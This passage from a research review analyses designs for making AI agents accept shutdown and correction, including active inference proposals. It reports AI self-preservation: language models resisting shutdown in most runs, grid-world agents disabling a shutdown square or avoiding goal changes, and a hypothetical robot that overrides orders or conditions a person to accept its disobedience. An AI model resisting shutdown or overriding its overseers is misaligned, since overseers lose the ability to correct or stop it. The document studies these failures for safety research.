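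Benavoli and colleagues find the same weakness in a bonus for obeying shutdown instructions. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, because Soares and colleagues found that a fixed one could give the robot a reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. It must also exceed the most the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. A robot with several tasks could gain more, so no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the robot would obey but couldn't tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one, because infinity plus any task value is still infinity.

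Their solution ranks the two goals instead of adding them. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This is a lexicographic ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones match. The preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the lower-ranked good can equal even a small amount of the higher-ranked one.

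An active inference agent can approximate this ranking if C gives bypassing the human a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any policy that might bypass her has an infinitely bad score. Policies that certainly don't bypass her keep finite scores, so the agent can still compare them. This avoids the problem with an infinite bonus. But if every policy might bypass her, perhaps because her message might not arrive, then every score is infinitely bad and the agent has no basis for choosing.

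A true lexicographic ordering would still let the agent choose, but could make it absurdly cautious. It would prefer a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of bypassing her to one with a two-in-a-billion chance, however much better the second was for her. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with ranking "do not kill" first. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that took the rule literally might refuse to drive out for coffee. They think an instruction to shut down is easier to rank first because it is relatively clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, such as by having a pilot take over when an autopilot shuts down.

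A programming shortcut could make the infinite penalty finite without anyone noticing. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, a program might replace zero with 10⁻¹⁶, which would make the penalty about 37 nats. With κ = 1 and a 5% error rate, an agent that is certain what the human wants would then bypass the human once the stakes exceeded about 740.

Benavoli and colleagues doubt that a robot can easily learn the ranking from examples of human preferences. If the examples leave out whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the robot learns whichever preference was more common and applies it in every situation. They suggest building in the ranking and learning only the preferences about tasks. In their full model, human error affects only the task preferences. Uncertainty can still give the robot a reason to ask about its task, but the robot obeys a shutdown instruction because of the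 ranking.

Thorstad describes a less formal version of this idea. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked because he would rather lose it than disobey. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running in general, but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. Thorstad uses this to answer a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Roughly, the theorem is that an agent will try to control its shutdown button whenever it has a preference about whether the button is pressed. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about the interference itself. An agent that cares about respecting requests would not fit that assumption, even if it were certain that its plan was good, but its designers would still have to make it care enough.

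Telling a system which instruction comes first can make it more likely to allow shutdown, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all from 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others. In a later test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so some of the original resistance may have come from confusion about the instructions.

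### Ranking by weight

Nayebi tries to get the benefits of a ranking from an ordinary weighted sum. The agent has five utility functions, in descending order of weight: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The task reward has fixed upper and lower limits, so the weights above it can be finite.

Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for the off switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for side effects and 1 for the task, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. The agent gets +1 for deference if it waits and −1 if it acts or switches itself off, so after weighting, waiting scores 20 points more on deference. Under the theorem's condition, waiting can lose at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on side effects and 2 on the task, or 19 in total, so it always scores higher overall. The condition leaves out the off switch because waiting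 doesn't interfere with it.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent with suitable weights always waits if it can, even if the human makes mistakes and regardless of what either side knows. It would therefore still wait after learning all of the human's preferences. In active inference terms, the weights in this example give waiting an advantage of 20 nats in C when κ = 1. As with any finite advantage, whether this is enough depends on the limit on the task reward. With the same weights but possible rewards from −1,000 to 1,000, an agent certain of what the human wants could gain 50 by bypassing a human who errs 5% of the time.

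An agent that always waits can waste what it knows, but honest communication may reduce the loss. In Garber and colleagues' first file deletion example, an assistant that always waits earns an average of 1, compared with 1.75 under the best plan without messages. Nayebi's setup lets the assistant send messages. The assistant has reason to say truthfully which version its code is for, because this helps with the task. By our calculation, the human would then approve only matching code, for an average payoff of 2. The loss remains if the human can't use the information, like the toddler in the self-driving car. Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a benefit to the human. The guarantee also requires that the human turn the agent off whenever her information suggests that its action would do more harm than good, and that shutting down not be harmful on average.

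The theorem extends to many rounds only if the agent discounts the future. This requirement excludes cases in which an agent that earns a reward for deferring in every round has a reason to bypass the human once. With the weights above, bypassing the human loses 20 units on the deference measure, but if this prevented a shutdown, the agent could earn 10 units for deferring in each later round.

Let d be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one round later, and let M be the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest reward. Each of the theorem's safety margins must exceed 2Md/(1 − d). The margin for side effects can't exceed the weight on side effects, which is less than a quarter of M because three larger weights also count towards M. By our calculation, the condition can therefore hold only if d is below one ninth, meaning that the agent values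 a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The guarantee doesn't cover the far-sighted agents that motivate the objection from fully updated deference.

Nayebi suggests hard-wiring the five utilities and having any agents the system creates inherit them. This resembles Carey's small, verified shutdown module, although there is more to verify. If someone tampers with the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever become incorrigible, but Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps are still possible.

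### Accepting correction without asking

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert an agent's goal so that the agent pursues it just as well but no longer resists changes to it. The paper treats shutdown as one such change. The method works even if the goal has nothing to do with human preferences.

The designers first let the agent freely accept or reject updates each time it acts. They reward each action by their estimate of how well it would serve the original goal if the agent rejected updates, even when the agent accepts them. They add a small bonus, δ, for accepting. The agent optimizes only for this immediate reward.

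Suppose doing a task is worth 10 and unplugging the off switch first takes 1 unit of effort. With a 50% chance of shutdown, the two sets of rewards are as follows.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Unplug first, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug first, accept updates | 9 | 9 + δ |

An agent with the original goal prefers to reject updates, while one with the transformed goal prefers to do the task and accept them. Accepting changes the reward only by δ, so any positive bonus is enough to make the agent accept, however high the stakes. This is an important advantage over a penalty in C or a habit of waiting.

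*Corrigibility Transformation* tests the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent crosses a square that shuts it down 90% of the time, unless the agent disables the square or rejects the shutdown. Over 64 training runs for each design, the transformed agents accepted shutdown 89% or 92% of the time, depending on the layout. Agents with the original goal and agents with an added reward for shutting down each accepted shutdown less than 10% of the time. Agents that couldn't reject a shutdown often learned to disable the square instead, the kind of evasion Carey warned about with hard-coded shutdown.

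In the second test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit could trigger a change of goal. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted almost 98% of these changes, and the original agents accepted about 5%. Agents that couldn't reject a change mostly avoided the fruit that triggered it. A large reward for accepting changes worked almost as well as the transformation here, but less well where fruit was scarcer.

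The method assumes that designers can provide a free and reliable way to reject updates, and that the original goal places no value on preventing updates for its own sake. It also works only if interfering with the off switch carries a penalty. If unplugging the switch raised the reward by 0.01 units, the third and fourth rewards in the table would be 10.01 and 10.01 + δ, and the agent would unplug it. Carey found the same weakness in utility indifference.

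Applying this to active inference would require another change, because accepting a shutdown can reduce the agent's epistemic value, by 0.21 nats in the earlier example. If designers transform only the pragmatic part of the score, δ would have to outweigh that loss for the agent to accept. They could avoid this by estimating the whole score, including epistemic value, as if the agent had rejected the shutdown.

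The transformed agent is corrigible in that it accepts correction, but it doesn't defer. It acts without asking and stops if someone tells it to. In the off-switch game, which lasts one round, the order to stop could come too late. *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges that an agent might do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and that people might not know what correction to make. An agent that waits for approval gives people a chance to prevent the damage, if they can recognise a bad proposal.

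### When the remedy does too much

Thorstad warns that measures against shutdown resistance can impose a "safety tax" by making agents less useful. His example comes from Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference about how long they run. This is meant to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown in order to keep running.

In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button because the extra time lets it collect more coins. A neutral agent plays each length about half the time and collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. If the longer game offered 100 coins and the shorter one offered 1, the neutral agent would average about 50 and the ordinary agent would get 100. The gap between them grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins.

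*Corrigibility Transformation* raises another objection to this type of training. An agent that ignores its influence on how long it runs plans for each possible length as if its choices didn't affect the odds of that length. It may therefore give too much weight to very unlikely situations, which can reduce its performance or even make it incorrigible.

Thorstad doubts that designers should accept such losses without better evidence that agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was possible. But the loss depends on the remedy. An agent that always waits for a human who errs 5% of the time loses at most 5% of what is at stake in each action, if it would have acted correctly on its own and asking carries no penalty. That may be acceptable for a hotel booking assistant, but a self-driving car that must brake within a fraction of a second could crash while waiting for approval.

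## What do active inference safety proposals say, and what has been tested?

Most of the remedies so far come from outside active inference, but researchers in the field have also proposed their own designs for safe agents. These differ in where they put human preferences. Some put them in C, so a correction is a new instruction, while others treat them as a hidden state like θ, so a correction is evidence about what the human wants.

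### Preferences as instructions

Active inference agents usually store their models as tables of numbers, which people find hard to read. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes building the agents from large language models and writing every part of the model in ordinary language. The agent's preferences, C, would become a list of value statements, such as an instruction to prefer simple solutions that pass every test. The agents would form a hierarchy with human values at the top, and each agent would pass preferences down to the agents below it. Designers would also build in safety constraints that the system can't change.

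Wen's framework has no hidden state for what humans want. A person corrects the agent by rewriting its preferences (C), and the agent doesn't have to infer anything from the correction. This makes the agent easy to correct if it allows the edit, but gives it no reason to do so.

Higher-level agents can send a preference with low precision if they aren't confident in it, and Wen expects this to make lower-level agents more open to new evidence. In a numerical agent, however, lowering preference precision only flattens the preference distribution C, so preferences have less influence on the agent's actions.

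Wen claims that the drive to minimise surprise makes an agent more corrigible. Active inference measures this kind of surprise against C, the agent's preferences over outcomes, so the drive would favour correction only if those preferences already did. The robot described earlier, which learned its preferences by counting outcomes, came to prefer finishing its task to being stopped, so minimising surprise gives it a reason to disable the button.

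Wen acknowledges that agents might develop ways to preserve themselves, and recommends monitoring what obsolete agents do when they face replacement. Wen's main safeguard is that agents must state such goals in readable language. But when discussing a rival approach, Wen warns that language models can learn to produce safe-sounding text that doesn't match their behaviour. The goals that agents state under Wen's own proposal could be misleading in the same way.

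In Wen's framework, an agent stops updating its beliefs and proceeds with confidence when its observations agree with its model. Errors can't spread beyond a lower-level agent without approval from the level above, but the approver is usually another agent. The framework doesn't require a confident agent at the top to keep consulting people. Wen proposes using a set of abstract visual puzzles to measure how agents respond to human feedback mid-task, but reports no experiments.

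### Preferences as something to infer

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose something much closer to the off-switch game. They define alignment as complying with another agent's preferences. In active inference, a person's preferences are part of her model of the world, so the AI has to infer that model from her behaviour. The AI starts out uncertain about her model, and its drive to reduce this uncertainty gives it a reason to ask her questions. Her corrections would be evidence, like anything else she does.

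Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the log-probability of her experiences under her own model, and harm as the negative of this. Their example is Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the First Law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. They would build in only the First Law, by giving the robot prior preferences (C) that favour low harm. They expect it to learn to obey because disobeying people harms them, and to protect itself because it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

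Learned obedience could persist even when the robot knows a person's preferences perfectly, because disobedience would still surprise her. By our calculations, if she expects the robot to obey 99% of the time, disobedience causes 4.6 nats more harm than obedience, while an outcome that her model gives a probability of one in a million causes 13.8 nats of harm. The robot would therefore still disobey to prevent that outcome. The harm from disobedience works like a penalty in C for bypassing her, and has the same weakness. Da Costa and colleagues accept that such a robot might override explicit orders for a person's own good.

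The penalty also depends on what she expects. If the robot has disobeyed so often that she expects obedience only half the time, obedience and disobedience are equally surprising and the penalty disappears. A robot that plans ahead could therefore get her used to disobedience so that later disobedience is less harmful by the robot's own measure.

The learned version of the Third Law is close to the argument for fully updated deference, since the robot protects itself to do more good later. Da Costa and colleagues also expect curiosity to dominate in a new environment only until the robot knows enough to pursue its preferences. They suggest restricting what the robot can do until it understands what benefits people. The restriction would be useful if people decided when the robot understood enough, but it gives the robot no reason to defer afterwards.

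They also argue that minimising expected free energy makes agents cautious by steering them away from outcomes that C makes unlikely. Whether it does depends on the shape of C. For the First Law, one option they suggest is a probability that falls exponentially with harm. Suppose a robot with this C must choose between causing 1 unit of harm for certain and a 10% chance of causing 10 units. Both choices have the same average log-probability, but the formula they use for G also rewards a spread of possible outcomes, so by our calculation the gamble scores 0.33 nats better. If the log-probability fell with the square of the harm instead, the gamble would be ten times as bad on average, and the robot would usually choose the small, certain harm.

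Da Costa and colleagues call their discussion of alignment conceptual. They cite a system that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps as evidence that agents can learn the structure of an environment. The alignment proposal also needs agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own, and they say nobody has developed such agents yet.

*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) gives the computer both a "preference prior", which is another name for C, and uncertain beliefs about the user's goals, with the user's actions as evidence. The computer's preferences should serve the user but needn't match the user's exactly. For example, a teaching program may need to assign work that a student dislikes now but will benefit from later. Such a program has a good reason to discount some objections, which makes it harder to tell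 a useful teaching program from one with the wrong goal.

Murray-Smith and colleagues expect curiosity to make a system try different settings, including how much autonomy it has. In the off-switch game, this could mean acting without asking, in order to see what happens. Once the system was sure of the user's goals, it would mostly just act on them. They warn that taking over people's tasks also takes away some of their freedom. Their paper contains no implementation or results, and leaves open how designers should elicit and check preferences, and how to combine those of different people.

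### Learning preferences from experts

In an earlier project, *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) tried to learn C from examples, because a preference for the final goal can be a poor guide to the steps before it. In one standard test, a car with a weak engine must back away from a hilltop goal to build up enough speed to reach it, but a C that favours being near the goal discourages this. Shin and colleagues trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs to predict what an expert would observe next in each situation. The agent used these predictions as its preferences.

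They tested the method on the car and two other simulated control tasks, averaging the results over 50 runs. They report that learned preferences worked better than hand-written ones, especially for the car, and that epistemic value made little difference. But the text and the table of settings label the versions differently, so both comparisons are hard to check. On the two tasks where they compared it with other methods, their method did better than an established form of inverse reinforcement learning. Simply imitating the expert worked about as well as their method for the car and better for balancing a pole.

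The experts were trained computer programs, so the experiment didn't involve human preferences. The agent also had no uncertainty about whether it had learned the right C, and nobody could correct it during a run. If the expert is never shut down in the examples, an agent trained this way may learn to avoid shutdown. For instance, under the counting scheme described earlier, 5,000 examples without a shutdown would give shutdown a probability of about 1 in 5,000, or a log-probability of −8.5.

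Some later experiments used preferences that were set by hand rather than learned, including Torresan and colleagues' grid world and a more recent driving simulation.

### A car that hears objections

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that must decide whether to cross a solid line to make way for an emergency vehicle. The car knows how its preferences depend on whether there is an emergency, but it is uncertain whether there is one. It starts with a 12.5% probability of an emergency, and the presence or absence of a siren correctly indicates the situation 87.5% of the time. By our calculation, hearing a siren once raises the probability to 50%, and hearing a second, independent siren signal raises it to 87.5%.

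The simulation covers seven combinations of road markings and emergencies, with ten decisions in each. When the line is solid and there is no emergency, the car stays in its lane but remains unsure of its choice. In an emergency, it crosses the line confidently even though other drivers honk at it.

Honking is the closest thing in this simulation to a human objection. The car prefers not to be honked at, but in its model, honking is equally likely whether or not there is an emergency. So it can't learn from honking that it was wrong about the emergency, just as a robot can't learn from a human who presses the off switch at random. The car is right to ignore the other drivers here, but it would ignore them for the same reason if it had mistaken some other noise for a siren.

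Constant and colleagues interpret the car's low confidence as vigilance, and argue that a car certain of its situation would be too rigid to respond to a siren. They suggest that a coloured light on the roof could show other drivers how confident the car is. A supervisor could use a similar signal to tell when an agent is about to stop asking, but not whether its confidence is justified. Constant and colleagues describe the model as a module designed for a specific task, and leave learning from experience for later work.

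### Knowing what someone wants is not enough

An agent can understand someone's preferences without acting on them. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent gives a fixed weight, w, to the other's payoff and 1 − w to its own.

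When w was zero, learning to predict the partner didn't make an agent cooperate. Agents cooperated reliably when both had a high enough w, but if only one did, the other exploited it. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that modelling a partner and valuing the partner's outcomes are separate abilities, and that designers have to provide the second.

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's w is 1. Suppose instead that the agent in the two-outcome example also gains 1 for itself whenever the action goes ahead, and that the human never errs. Acting is worth (1 − w) + w(2p − 1), and waiting is worth p. By our calculation, waiting is better only if w is above one half, however uncertain the agent is. With a lower w, the agent would bypass the human even at 60% confidence, because its own gain counts for more than the harm she might suffer.

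### The closest test so far

*Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (Paterson, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the off-switch game. A simulated user wants a robot arm to touch two of four objects at the same time, but the system doesn't know which two. In each cycle, the system previews a possible movement, and the user indicates whether the movement is satisfactory. One part of the system chooses the most informative preview and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Another part moves the arm, giving more weight to the objects the user probably wants it to touch.

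If all six possible pairs start out equally likely, the system has 1.79 nats of uncertainty. Each answer can remove at most 0.69 nats, so the system needs at least three answers to be certain. Paterson and colleagues tested arms with three to six links, running 576 episodes with this feedback and 576 in which they told the arm the user's true preferences from the start. The arm could complete the task using feedback, but it succeeded less often than when it was told the preferences. The system didn't always identify the right pair, but it could still succeed because touching extra objects carried no penalty.

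This experiment treats preferences as a hidden state and corrections as evidence, as in our translation of the off-switch game. But the arm plans and carries out a new movement after every answer, so a negative answer doesn't stop it. The system also asks in every cycle, so it never has to decide whether asking is still worthwhile. The part that moves the arm ignores epistemic value, so the experiment doesn't test how curiosity competes with preferences. Paterson and colleagues note that the simulated user answers according to the same model the system uses to interpret the answers. The experiment therefore excludes the misunderstandings that can make an agent wrongly confident.

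A search of preprints posted since 2024 found no simulation of an active inference agent that has an off switch or can choose between acting and waiting for human approval. Such work may exist elsewhere, but the thresholds calculated here for when an agent stops deferring are untested predictions.

The robot arm experiment could test them with a few changes. Some movements would need to harm the user, and a refusal would need to cancel the movement. The system would also need two more options, moving without asking and switching itself off. Researchers could then use the payoffs from the two-outcome example to check whether the system stops asking at the confidence levels calculated earlier, with and without epistemic value. They could then give it a wrong model of the user and count the harmful movements it makes after it stops asking.
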